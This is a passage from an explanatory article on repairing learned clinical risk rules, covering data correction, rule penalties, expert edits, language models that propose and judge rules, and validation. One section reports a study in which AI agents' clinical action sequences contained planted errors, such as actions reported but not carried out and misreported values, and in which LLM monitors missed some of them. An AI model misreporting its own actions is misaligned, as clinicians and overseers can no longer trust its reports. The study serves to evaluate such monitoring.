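|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and relearn | A coding error or filled-in value produced the rule, and the analyst can find the true values or mark them as missing | The whole derivation and the survey |
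| Add the missing variable | A hidden confounder explains the gap, and staff will know its value when the model makes a prediction | The whole derivation and the survey |
| Delete the rule | The rule is wrong for the intended use, and nobody can correct its cause | The weights and the rank gaps |
| Penalise the rule | No check explains the gap | The weights |
| Rewrite its conditions | The rule describes a real danger but has a wrong threshold or lacks a condition | The rule's risk and the weights |
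| Add an exception | The rule holds for most patients but not for a group that staff can recognise | The risks of both groups |

Correcting the data is usually the best repair because it reaches every rule the fault affects, including those that nobody disputed. For the Boston records, the analyst could mark the coma scores of patients with breathing tubes as missing and derive the rules again. Clinicians then have to rate the new rules, but the analyst can save some of their time by asking only about rules whose subgroups have changed substantially.

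Adding intubation as a variable would let the algorithm separate intubated patients from the rest. Gennatas and colleagues used intubation only to explain the disagreement. Their repaired models kept the original 17 variables, so their results show the effect of deleting and penalising rules, but not of adding the confounder. A new variable also needs the same checks as the others. Intubation is a doctor's decision, so it may indicate a different degree of illness in a hospital that intubates earlier.

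An exception has to apply to the whole prediction. If an analyst adds "AND no asthma" to one rule in an ensemble, the other rules that asthmatic patients meet still add their weights to the prediction. It is safer to withhold the prediction and refer these patients to a doctor. In a rule list, the analyst can do this by adding a new first line, but must then recalculate the risks on the later lines because asthmatic patients no longer reach them.

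### Hard removal and the soft penalty

Expert-augmented machine learning offers two ways to reduce the influence of discordant rules. Both choose the weights that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, a₀ + Σₖ aₖ rₖ(xᵢ)) + λ Σₖ wₖ P(aₖ)

The first part is the same as in the lasso regression that selected the rules. It measures how badly the model fits the outcomes, and aₖ is again the weight of rule *k*. The second part is the penalty:

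- P(aₖ) measures the size of the weight. It is |aₖ| in a lasso and aₖ² in a ridge regression. A ridge penalty on a small weight is tiny, so ridge regression shrinks weights but hardly ever makes them exactly zero.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty on all rules.
- wₖ is a multiplier for each rule, which depends on how far clinicians and data disagree about it.

In hard removal, wₖ is 1 for rules within the threshold and infinite for rules beyond it. An infinite penalty forces a rule's weight to zero, so in practice the analyst deletes those rules and refits the rest.

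The soft penalty uses ridge regression with the multiplier

wₖ = 1 + γ × |gapₖ| / (SDₖ + 4 × SDₘₐₓ)

Here gapₖ is the rank gap, SDₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings of that rule, and SDₘₐₓ is the largest standard deviation of any rule. γ (gamma) sets how much extra penalty a rank gap adds. If γ is zero, every rule gets an ordinary ridge penalty. If λ is zero, there is no penalty, whatever the value of γ. Since SDₖ lies between zero and SDₘₐₓ, the denominator lies between four and five times SDₘₐₓ, so disagreement among the clinicians can reduce the extra penalty by at most 20%.

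In the earlier example with five invented rules, the largest SD is 1.1, so 4 × SDₘₐₓ is 4.4. With γ = 5, the multipliers are:

| Rule | Rank gap | SD | Multiplier | Share of weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| B | −2 | 0.6 | 1 + 5 × 2 / 5.0 = 3.0 | 25% |
| C | +1 | 1.1 | 1 + 5 × 1 / 5.5 = 1.9 | 34% |
| D | +1 | 0.8 | 1 + 5 × 1 / 5.2 = 2.0 | 34% |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% |

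The last column shows a simple case in which the loss is squared error, the subgroups are the same size and don't overlap, and λ is set so that an ordinary ridge penalty would halve each weight. The share of each weight that remains is 1 / (1 + wₖ). Real rules overlap, so their weights also depend on one another.

C and D lose more of their weight than A and E only because B displaced them in the ranking, so it is worth dealing with the clearest faults and ranking the remaining rules again before calculating any penalties.

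A value of γ from one study can't be reused in another, because the gap is counted in places and longer lists have larger gaps. A rule with the same SDs as B but a gap of 49, the largest in the adult mortality study, would have a multiplier of 50.

Digitale and colleagues used a different soft penalty, with |gap| / SD as the multiplier. A rule with no gap then has no penalty, and close agreement among the raters affects the penalty much more. This formula penalises their rule about surgery almost twice as heavily as their rule about leg movement, although the surgery rule has a smaller gap (15 places against 22). The adult study's formula would reverse the order. With γ = 5, and if 1.06 was the largest SD, the multipliers would be 17.1 for surgery and 21.8 for leg movement.

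The soft penalty suits doubtful rules, because it keeps whatever information they contain. It is a poor repair for a rule known to be dangerous. Suppose a rule like the asthma rule has a weight of −0.8, which multiplies the odds of death by 0.45. If the penalty cuts the weight to a quarter, the rule still lowers the odds by 18%. Hard removal is also easier to explain to clinicians, because they can see that the rule is gone. But it can discard too much information. When Gennatas and colleagues kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely, the model became less accurate even on the recoded and later records.

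### Why the penalty needs data from another source

Analysts normally choose λ by cross-validation on the training records. For an expert penalty, this tends to select λ = 0, because a faulty rule predicts well in the records that contain the fault.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding fault makes mortality in a subgroup appear to be 8% at the training hospital, while a second hospital with correct coding records 20%. A penalty moves the model's prediction from 8% to 10%. This raises the squared error at the training hospital from 0 to 4 (in squared percentage points) and lowers it at the second hospital from 144 to 100. An analyst who tunes the penalty at the training hospital will therefore reject it, while one who tunes it at the second will want a stronger one.

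Gennatas and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The soft version did best with no penalty (γ = 0) on held-out patients from the training source, but did better with γ above zero on the recoded records and on patients from later years. The later patients were a useful contrast partly because the hospital had changed its record software in 2008. With a small training set, cross-validation may choose some penalty, but only because shrinking weights reduces overfitting, so this isn't evidence that the clinicians were right.

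Choosing the penalty properly requires three sources of data: one to train the model, one to set the penalty or threshold, and one to test the result. Digitale and colleagues had only two, so they reported every version of their model instead of choosing the best. A score overstates a model's performance when the same patients are used to choose the model and to test it.

Data from another hospital don't help if they contain the same coding fault or treatment effect. For example, dropping the asthma rule would probably never improve a model's measured accuracy on ordinary hospital records. The analyst has to remove such a rule because of how the hospital will use the model, and accept that measured accuracy may fall.

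### Rewriting rules in the instability alert study

The instability alert system has no weights to shrink, because any rule can set off an alert on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore deleted some rules and rewrote others.

The team deleted 209 of the 389 rules, leaving 180. The criterion based on expert scores and accuracy can't explain at least 79 of these deletions, and the paper's main text doesn't give the number of rules excluded for contradictory trends. All 180 final rules use heart rate and blood pressure, so the team may also have dropped or rewritten rules that lacked one of them, but this is a guess. Another team could not repeat the selection from the description in the main text.

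Fifteen experts then reviewed the remaining rules using a table of 180 rules by 40 variables. For each rule they could change existing conditions or add new ones, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Afterwards, a program searched a grid of possible thresholds for the values that worked best with the new conditions. The experts saw only training cases and did not know how the rules performed on the test sets.

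This division of work is sensible. A doctor may know that falling blood pressure is more worrying when the heart rate is rising, but not how steep the fall must be in units of a standardised trend score. However, the search for thresholds can bring back an old fault, because it uses the same training records that produced the rule. A rule with nine conditions and five possible thresholds for each also has almost two million versions, and some will fit the training cases by luck.

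Voting on conditions one at a time can create a rule that nobody proposed. Suppose five experts want conditions A and B, five want B and C, and five want A and C. Each condition gets 10 of the 15 votes, so the rule ends up with all three. This rule is stricter than any expert intended and gives fewer or later alerts. Wang and colleagues suggest that cautious expert rules may explain why their system missed more than half of the events. The experts could instead vote on complete versions of each rule.

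The F1 score on the internal test set rose from 0.52 to 0.56 over the whole process. The paper doesn't separate the effects of deletion, rewriting and new thresholds, so it's unclear which of them helped.

### GAM Changer: editing a risk curve by hand

Doctors can correct some models themselves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing models that add up a separate risk curve for each variable. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, replaces it with a straight line, sets it to zero, or makes it rise or fall steadily. For a steady rise, the program makes the smallest changes that remove every dip, giving more weight to parts of the curve with more patients.

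The team edited a model of death from pneumonia, trained on the same 14,199 patients as the asthma rule, and a model of sepsis treatment in 26,564 children. These were some of the changes:

| Model | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers the risk | Set to zero | Asthmatic patients probably received earlier and more intensive care |
| Pneumonia | Risk falls sharply after age 100 | Same risk as slightly younger patients | Few patients, and a danger of denying them care |
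| Pneumonia | Risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Straight line from 81 to 87 | Patients just below the jump could miss care |
| Sepsis | Risk peaks at a temperature of 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological reason for more danger at 96°F than at 95°F |
| Sepsis | Risk dips between 103 and 104°F | Flattened | Doctors may have waited to see whether drugs reduced the fever |
| Sepsis | Risk falls at very low blood pressure | Kept at the higher level | False alarms are safer than missed cases |

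For high breathing rates, the physician who edited the sepsis model removed only the dips and kept a plateau that includes many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. A straight line would have removed the plateau, as would a rule that penalised all odd shapes equally.

Some edits meant choosing which errors to accept. Many of the very low blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the edit rates those children as high risk because the physician preferred false alarms to missing a child with sepsis. Wang, Kale and colleagues note that they would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

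The program shows how each edit changes accuracy, overall and among the patients the edit affects. Changing the curve after age 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false predictions of death, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Because the 5,000 patients came from the training data, this small loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the edit was right.

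Different people also make different edits. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that predicted a lower chance of repayment for people with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to keep the relationship simple and the other to avoid punishing people with no debt. Another declined to change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

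A team can reduce this variation by agreeing on criteria beforehand. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, had two senior physicians and the model's developer review 85 risk curves and surfaces. The reviewers spent four hours looking for four problems: unfair differences in care, faults in the data, conflicts with medical knowledge, and effects that nobody could interpret. They found at least one problem in 33 of the 85 and removed 18. They removed one only if its problem was clear and affected many patients, but they considered this boundary vague and expected another team to draw it differently.

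### The cancer early warning project: composing rules from suggestions

In the projects above, experts corrected a finished model. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024) describes a project that instead gave experts the learned rules as suggestions to work on. The project aimed to predict unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital up to three days ahead, using 16,670 daily smartphone diary entries in which 214 cancer patients recorded their symptoms and wellbeing.

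An expert first wrote rules without help, such as one for fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough. These rules identified none of the 54 unplanned visits in the diaries. The team then used a rule learner. Only 1% of diary entries came shortly before or on the day of a visit, and the learner produced no rules until the team weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false alarm. On patients the learner had not seen, its rules caught 6 of 32 critical entries and gave 122 false alarms.

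Two oncologists then decided whether to accept, reject or change each rule. In an earlier report on the project, *An Early Warning System that combines Machine Learning and a Rule-Based Approach*, Witschel, Laurenzi and colleagues (2023) say that experts accepted 3 of 12 rules unchanged, rejected 3 and modified 6. One rule predicted a visit if the diagnosis mentioned a "clip marker" and the patient's wellbeing fell below 75 out of 100. Doctors use the marker to show the position of a breast tumour while chemotherapy shrinks it before surgery. Chemotherapy normally makes patients feel worse, so the experts wanted a warning only if wellbeing had been falling for several days and the patient also had nausea or fatigue.

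That repair needed a variable for the trend in wellbeing, which the data didn't yet contain. For four of the six modified rules, the experts changed the recommended action instead of the conditions. For instance, they suggested increasing the painkiller dose or continuing to watch a symptom instead of sending the patient to a doctor. An algorithm could hardly have learned these alternatives, because the data recorded only visits.

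When the team tested one added condition, a larger share of the rule's alerts were correct, but the rule caught fewer events. Adding an AND condition can never increase the number of events a rule catches. Most of the other suggestions were still untested in 2024. The project shows that doctors can improve suggested rules more easily than they can write rules from scratch, but it doesn't show that the resulting system works.

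### When a deleted rule's signal returns

Refitting the model after deleting a rule recalculates the other weights and may shift the deleted rule's influence to a similar rule. Suppose two rules cover nearly the same patients. With a mild ridge penalty, each has a weight of −0.38, and together they multiply the odds of death by 0.47. If the analyst deletes one and refits the model, the other's weight becomes about −0.73, which multiplies the odds by 0.48, so the predictions hardly change.

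In the Boston data, many combinations of rules could easily stand in for a deleted one, because the other variables together indicate which patients had a breathing tube. In Hegselmann and colleagues' model, the team removed a curve for variation in a measure of blood acidity over three days, but kept one for its variation over a single day.

The analyst can check whether a deleted rule's signal has returned by comparing the model's average prediction for that rule's subgroup before and after the repair. If the prediction has barely moved towards what clinicians expected, other rules are having the same effect as the deleted one. The analyst can then delete the whole group of similar rules or add the confounder as a variable.

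Editing a model without refitting it also prevents the signal from moving to other curves. When GAM Changer set the asthma effect to zero, the other curves did not change. But related curves, such as those for chronic lung disease and chest pain, may already contain the same error, and the published edits changed only age and asthma.

### When a deletion hides a fault in the data

Deleting a disputed rule can also remove the evidence of a fault that still distorts other rules. In the adult mortality study, at least eight of the 12 most disputed rules use the coma score, and at least nine use the oxygen ratio. Other rules that use these variables may have the same fault but show small gaps only because two errors happened to cancel out.

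When a variable is suspect, the check is to list every rule that uses it, disputed or not, and recalculate each rule's risk with corrected values or without the affected patients. Hegselmann and colleagues took a similar approach when they removed all five curves that used a test of blood clotting time. Their hospital had changed how it measured clotting time in 2019, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied.

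The analyst should also report the fault to whoever maintains the data, because deleting a rule from one model doesn't correct the data for other users. There can be many of them. By the end of 2018, more than 10,000 publications had cited the MIMIC databases.

### When an edit rests on a few cases

Experts may rewrite a rule to fit a few patients they remember or have just seen. In the cancer project, the experts thought that slight fever and somewhat reduced wellbeing did not justify a warning. They supposed that the patient who had made the unplanned visit was rather careful and would have recovered anyway. This may be true, but nothing in the diary could confirm it. Every rule in the final set also covered at least two patients. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed too that their reviewers tended to invent explanations for risk curves without clear evidence.

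The analyst should count the patients and outcomes that an edit affects, and test it on patients whom the experts haven't seen. A second group of clinicians can also compare the edited rule with the original without knowing which is which. If an edit affects very few patients, such as those over 100 with pneumonia, there may not be enough data to test it. The team can still make the edit for safety, but should describe it as a judgement, not a finding.

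Requiring a minimum number of cases protects against the same problem in learned rules. Each unplanned visit in the cancer project produced up to four positive entries, one for the day of the visit and one for each of the three days before. The team required at least five positive entries per rule, so no rule could come from a single visit.

Repeated testing can undo these protections. Witschel and colleagues planned to accept a modified rule if it did well enough on the test set, and to repeat this until the results stopped improving. Each round fits the rules a little more closely to the test patients. A team working this way needs another set of patients that nobody uses until the editing is over.

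### What to record

GAM Changer saves every edit with the time, an identifier, a description and a copy of the model, so that users can return to an earlier version. They have to confirm each edit before saving the final model. A record of this kind suits rules as well, but it should also include the evidence. For the disputed coma score rule in the Boston data, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
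|---|---|
| Original rule | Low coma score, fast heart rate, low urea and good oxygen ratio |
| Disagreement | Clinicians ranked the risk 43 places higher than the data |
| Cause and evidence | Patients with breathing tubes had the lowest score; the database's managers confirmed this |
| Repair | Mark those scores as missing, add intubation and relearn |
| Alternatives rejected | Deleting the rule, because other rules use the same score |
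| Other rules affected | Every rule that uses the coma score |
| Effect | Number of patients whose prediction changed, and the subgroup's average prediction before and after |
| Data used | Which patients the team used to choose the repair, and which it kept for testing |
| Responsibility | Who proposed the repair, who approved it, and when |
| Remaining doubt | Other hospitals may score sedated patients differently |

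The record should cover the rules the team reviewed and kept as well as those it changed. It should also give the number of rules deleted for each reason, so that the totals add up.

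## Using language models to propose, review and revise rules

Clinicians have time to review only a limited number of rules. Reviewing all 2,000 candidates in the adult mortality study would have taken each clinician about 11 hours. Language models, which produce text and code from written instructions, work much faster. Developers now use them to propose rules, judge whether the rules are medically plausible, and rewrite rules after wrong predictions.

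When a language model proposes the rules, medical knowledge shapes them from the start, so fewer of them are surprising than when an algorithm only searches the records. But a surprising rule led Gennatas and colleagues to the miscoded coma scores. If a system produces only plausible rules, a fault like that can go unnoticed.

### AgentScore: a model proposes and fixed tests select

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, describe AgentScore, which builds checklists of up to six rules. Each rule a patient meets adds one point, and a total at or above a threshold means high risk. The system works in four stages:

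1. A language model receives a description of the task, the names of the variables and summary figures, but no individual records. It proposes rules in a restricted grammar, which allows thresholds, ranges, categories, ratios, changes over time and short AND/OR combinations.
2. A program tests each rule. The rule must reach an AUC of 0.60 on its own, and must not largely duplicate a rule already kept.
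3. A second prompt accepts or rejects each remaining rule as a clinical statement. It can't change a rule or rescue one that failed the statistical test.
4. A third prompt combines the accepted rules into a checklist and revises it. The program keeps the version that performs best on validation patients and sets the threshold.

The AUC test excludes small groups. For a single yes/no rule, the AUC is

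0.5 + (share of patients with the outcome who meet the rule − share of patients without it who meet the rule) / 2

An AUC of 0.60 therefore requires a difference of 20 percentage points, which is impossible for a rule that covers less than a fifth of the patients with the outcome. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patients, the 40 patients over 80 with low blood pressure had the highest risk of death. They accounted for 16 of the 80 deaths (20%) and 24 of the 920 survivors (2.6%). A rule that selects these patients has an AUC of 0.587, so AgentScore would discard it before the plausibility review.

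The researchers tested AgentScore on eight prediction tasks from two American hospital databases, including death, kidney injury and long stays. Its average AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for a decision tree and 0.72 for logistic regression. Two methods that learn short points scores averaged 0.68 and 0.66, but the researchers restricted these methods' weights to −1, 0 and 1, which may have made them less accurate. When a language model wrote checklists without the tests and feedback, the average fell to 0.59. The researchers didn't try removing only the plausibility prompt, so its contribution is unknown.

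AgentScore also did better than established clinical scores in two external validations. To predict deaths in intensive care, the researchers trained it on data from one hospital and tested it on data from another. Its AUC was 0.738, against 0.759 for an older method that selects checklist items without a language model. To predict deaths from cystic fibrosis, they trained it on British patients and tested it on Canadian ones. Its AUC was only 0.601, against 0.454 for the older method. The outcome occurred in 4.9% of the British data and 32% of the Canadian data, so the two registries may not have recorded exactly the same outcome.

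Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from one of the other methods. They preferred to use the AgentScore version in 81% of comparisons. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had told them to assume that both were equally accurate, so the clinicians were judging format and ease of use. Some objected to weights such as +3 and +5 in the competing scores. The accuracy tests had not allowed such weights, so the clinicians apparently saw different scores from the ones tested.

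Two of the published checklists contain items that a clinician might have questioned. One predicts a stay of more than three days in intensive care. Three of its six items are the verbal, eye and movement parts of the coma scale, and three points mean high risk. A sedated patient who is given the lowest scores is therefore high risk on these items alone, but would get no points from them in a hospital that records sedated patients as normal. The items may still predict well, since patients on ventilators tend to stay longer, but they would partly indicate whether the patient has a breathing tube.

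The other checklist, which predicts death among patients with heart failure, gives a point for a creatinine level between 1.5 and 5.0. Creatinine builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail, so a patient with a level of 6.0 has worse kidney function but gets no point from this item. Dialysis or a small number of patients might explain the upper limit. The item had still passed the plausibility prompt.

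### Medical Heuristic Learning: rules as code

In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues use a language model to write a complete set of rules as a short Python program. The program either follows a series of branches or adds up points. The finished program runs without the language model.

The first version of the program draws on two sources. One is a statistical summary of the training records, with each variable's distribution and its association with the outcome. The other is a table of medical expectations, which the language model writes from the task description and the variable names alone. For each variable, the table gives the expected effect, a reason, a suggested threshold and a level of confidence, much like a blinded clinician's ratings. The model then combines both sources in the program. The system doesn't measure conflicts between the table and the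 data, although an analyst could look for them.

The model then revises the program in rounds. In each round, it receives some of the training patients whom the current version misclassified, some whose classification the latest edit changed from right to wrong, and all earlier versions with their stated reasons. It makes a small change to a threshold, weight or condition. The system keeps every version that passes its automatic checks, even if the predictions are worse. At the end, the system selects the version that performs best on separate validation patients. The model never receives the validation results, so it can't fit the rules to those patients.

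Xu and colleagues follow one run on 3,000 patients from a private critical care database. The first version of the program, v0, identified about 95% of patients with the outcome but only about 15% of those without it. Half of the patients had the outcome, so v0 flagged about 90% of all patients. The first few revisions mainly reduced false alarms, and later ones adjusted the balance between false alarms and missed cases. The system selected v9. Over three runs with the same settings, the final programs identified on average 79% of test patients with the outcome and 63% of those without it. At those rates, about one alert in five would be correct if only 10% of patients had the outcome.

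A reviewer can see what changed in each version and read the stated reason. But the same model writes both the change and the reason, and the automatic checks don't establish that the reason is medically correct.

The method compared best with other methods when training data was very limited. With ten training patients from the critical care database, its accuracy was 64%, while none of the ten comparison methods exceeded 59%. Most of the useful information probably came from the language model's medical knowledge, since ten patients provide little evidence. With 3,000 training patients, the method's accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for XGBoost.

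It also performed better when one outcome was rare in the training data. With about 20 positive cases among 1,000 training patients, the rules identified 76% of positive test patients, while XGBoost identified 1.5%. The comparison put XGBoost at a disadvantage, because the researchers used a fixed 50% cut-off for it and didn't give the rare cases extra weight. An analyst would normally adjust either the cut-off or the weighting.

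On a second task, predicting depression from substances in the blood, accuracy was between 53% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The F1 score was between 0.59 and 0.62, below the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every patient as depressed.

The researchers also simulated a change in hospital records, in which one set of sepsis criteria replaced another and only 40 new training patients were available. Revising the old rules gave an F1 score of 0.685, against 0.665 for starting from scratch. Accuracy was 59% for both. The revised rules had a higher F1 score because they flagged more patients, not because they were better at distinguishing between patients.

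### The Reflective Cognitive Architecture: a model as the checker

*Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third design, the Reflective Cognitive Architecture. One language model predicts each patient's outcome using written rules, and another rewrites the rules after wrong predictions. A third prompt instructs a model to compare the new rules with a summary of the training data and remove those that seem too specific or poorly supported.

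AgentScore calculates each rule's performance, whereas this checker is a language model that reads a summary. If the summary covers only one variable at a time, it can't show the risk for patients who meet several conditions together. Each new prediction also needs a language model, so the same written rules could give different answers if the model changes.

Shao and colleagues report that their method predicts better than many other methods. One of their main datasets has only 315 cancer patients, with about 63 in the test set, so a difference of three correct predictions would change the accuracy by almost five percentage points.

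### Can a model replace the clinicians?

The main reasons to use a language model as the reviewer are scale and cost. A training run of AgentScore makes up to 220 calls to a language model and costs about $1.12, or half a cent per call. At that price, one review of all 2,000 candidate rules in the adult mortality study would cost about $10. The study's 15 clinicians would have needed a total of 165 hours to review them all, and Gennatas and colleagues paid them $1,500 to rate 126 rules.

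A language model can also read a database's entire documentation without getting tired, including notes like the one on coma scores, which most users of the Boston data had ignored.

A language model that receives only the rule and the variable names cannot tell how a hospital records its data. "Coma score below 8" looks like a sound sign of danger even if the low scores come from patients who are sedated rather than comatose. A more capable model would have the same problem unless someone gave it the documentation or the relevant records.

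A model may also repeat clinicians' beliefs, because it learns from the publications they read and write. If the literature exaggerates the danger of old age in intensive care, the model and clinicians may both overestimate the same rule's risk. The asthma rule is a poor test of whether a model can avoid such mistakes, because the problem with this rule is well known and a model may reject it based on an explanation in its training text. The training text would not contain an explanation for a pattern that nobody has published.

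The wording of the question matters for language models as it does for clinicians. AgentScore's second prompt has the model judge whether a rule is coherent and defensible, but doctors could defend even the asthma rule. A better prompt would have the model estimate the subgroup's risk, as clinicians did in the surveys.

The direct way to test whether a model can replace clinicians in judging rules is to have both rate the same rules, then check the ones they disagree on against patient records. AgentScore's study didn't make this comparison, because its clinicians judged complete checklists rather than the individual rules that the model had accepted or rejected when prompted to assess plausibility.

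### Evidence from planted errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether language models can detect errors in the work of other AI systems. Ghafouri took 193 correct sequences of actions, such as looking up a potassium result and ordering a dose, in a simulated patient record system and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. A rule-based program also checked them for errors such as wrong doses and missing laboratory tests.

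| Planted error | Cases | Caught by the program | Caught by most of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
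| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the program and the majority vote caught 97% of the errors, because each caught some that the other missed. The program raised no false alarms, but only because Ghafouri had required every correct sequence to pass it.

When the models were given only the final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and with one set of instructions they flagged 56% of the correct sequences as faulty. They performed much better when given the actions and the data from the patient record. Adding the AI system's own reasoning made them worse at detecting misreported values. In a sample of 40 cases that a model had called safe, nine of the explanations acknowledged that a value contradicted the record. This suggests that a reviewer should be given the relevant data, but not another model's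 reasons for a rule.

Using several models together helped only a little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Ghafouri measured performance as the share of faulty sequences flagged minus the share of correct ones flagged. The best single model scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85. Medical training didn't guarantee better results. A medical version of one model missed four of nine tenfold overdoses and scored 0.73, against 0.81 for the general version.

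These percentages don't apply to learned rules. Ghafouri planted clear errors in short tasks, and the evidence of them was usually in the record, whereas a faulty rule can agree perfectly with the record, as the asthma rule did. The six models were also fairly small, and stronger ones might catch more errors. Studies of AI-written medical text that Ghafouri reviews give further reason for caution. In one, doctors and models agreed less about clinical reasoning and safety than about the quality of the text. In another, models did little better than chance at noticing omissions from clinical notes.

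### Which rules to give a model first

An analyst can start with an ordinary program that finds impossible values, contradictory conditions, near-duplicates and very small subgroups. The program can also flag thresholds close to a value used to fill in missing data, a check that would have caught both disputed oxygen rules in the adult mortality study. A language model can then put the remaining rules into plain language, look up unusual codes in the documentation and estimate each subgroup's risk without seeing the outcomes.

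Rules based on well-documented measurements can go to the model first if they won't affect decisions about treatment. The following rules still need a clinician, whatever the model's verdict:

- rules that could lead staff to withhold or delay care, especially those that lower a patient's predicted risk
- rules that depend on staff decisions, such as ordering a test or inserting a breathing tube
- rules that use scores which staff can't properly assess in some patients
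- rules whose risk in the data differs widely from the model's estimate

Clinicians should also review a random sample of the rules that the model accepted, without seeing its verdict or reasons. If they review 60 and find no faults, up to about 5% of the accepted rules could still be faulty, or about 100 out of 2,000.

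## Testing whether the repaired model predicts better

After clinicians or a language model have reviewed the rules, the analyst still has to test whether the repaired model predicts better than the original. The result depends largely on where the test patients come from.

### What to expect

On new patients from the training source, the repaired model will usually do about as well as the original or slightly worse. Deleting a faulty rule should raise the AUC only at a hospital whose records don't contain the same fault. Different combinations of results point to different explanations:

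| Training source | Another source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Gain | The deleted rules were spurious, or the original model fitted its own source too closely |
| Small loss | No change | The deleted rules had little influence elsewhere, or gains and losses cancelled out |
| Loss | Loss | The deleted rules were sound, or both sources contain the same fault |
| Gain | Gain | The original model was overfitted, and any simplification might have helped |

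A small drop in predictive performance on data from the training source is not evidence that the clinicians were right, because deleting rules at random would probably also cause a small drop.

### Adult mortality: recoded and later records

Gennatas and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the MIMIC-II cases and tested them on three sets of records: the other 30%, all the MIMIC-II patients after the database's managers had recoded some variables, and roughly 19,500 new cases from 2008 to 2012. They had sorted the rules into five groups and removed one group at a time, starting with the rules that disagreed most with clinicians' judgement. The AUC fell on the held-out 30%, but on the recoded and later records it rose until only the 53 rules that agreed most closely were left, when it fell. The paper plots these changes but doesn't give their size in the text, so it is hard to judge whether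 they would matter on a ward.

The recoded set has the same patients and outcomes as before, so only the recoding can explain why the repaired model now does better than the original. But the set includes the patients used to train the models, so it can't show how either model performs on new people. The later set contains new people, but they came to the same hospital, which probably still had many of the same doctors and treatment habits.

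The clinicians' ratings also seemed to reduce the amount of training data needed. Gennatas and colleagues drew ten samples of each size from the training records and tested the resulting models on MIMIC-III. The AUC levelled off at about 400 patients when the models used only the rules in the two groups of closest agreement, and at about 800 when they used all the rules. Even with 6,400 training patients, models using the smaller set of rules had a better AUC (p = 0.001).

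However, the researchers used the 400 patients only to set the weights. The rules and their rank gaps came from the full training set of about 17,000 patients, so a hospital with 400 records could not reproduce the result from scratch. A model with fewer rules also has fewer weights to estimate, so it might need fewer patients no matter who chose the rules. There is some evidence that this is not the only reason for the smaller model's advantage, because the advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III, where it still had fewer weights.

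The small p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten samples came from one database and shared many patients, and all the models relied on the same 15 clinicians. The test shows that the result didn't depend on which training patients the researchers drew, but not that it would hold with another panel of clinicians or at another hospital.

### Child extubation: a gain of 0.007

Digitale and colleagues tested seven repaired versions of their model. This table gives each version's AUC, with the difference from the original model and its 95% interval in brackets:

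| Version | Later patients in the first unit | Patients in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 (−0.005; −0.013 to 0.003) | 0.796 (+0.005; −0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule deleted | 0.814 (−0.003; −0.008 to 0.002) | 0.797 (+0.006; 0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 (−0.003; −0.009 to 0.003) | 0.799 (+0.007; 0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules deleted | 0.813 (−0.004; −0.011 to 0.003) | 0.797 (+0.006; 0.0004 to 0.012) |
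| 7 rules deleted | 0.810 (−0.008; −0.015 to −0.001) | 0.797 (+0.006; −0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules deleted | 0.808 (−0.009; −0.016 to −0.002) | 0.795 (+0.003; −0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 (−0.009; −0.016 to −0.002) | 0.796 (+0.004; −0.002 to 0.011) |

The results follow the expected pattern, but the gain is tiny. An AUC difference of 0.007 means that out of 1,000 pairs of four-hour periods, one successful and one unsuccessful in each pair, the repaired model ranks about seven more pairs correctly. The second unit had 201 successful extubations. If each counted in one period, moving three of these periods from the bottom of the ranking to the middle would raise the AUC by about as much. Digitale and colleagues say the differences are unlikely to be clinically meaningful, and suggest that the patients in the two units were too similar for a larger gain. Both units also use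 the same brand of record software.

Digitale and colleagues had no separate data for choosing among the seven versions, so the best score may be slightly too high. The effect is small, since the average gain across all seven was 0.005. An analyst who compared the repaired versions only on the first unit's test patients would also have picked the one with three rules deleted.

The comparison has a bigger weakness, because the repaired models differ from the original in their regression method as well as their rules. The original model's weights came from a lasso regression, while all seven repaired versions used ridge regression. That change alone can alter how well a model performs elsewhere. All seven versions beat the original by at least 0.003 in the second unit, which is consistent with the switch to ridge producing part of the gain. A ridge model with all 46 rules would show how much,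 but the paper doesn't report one.

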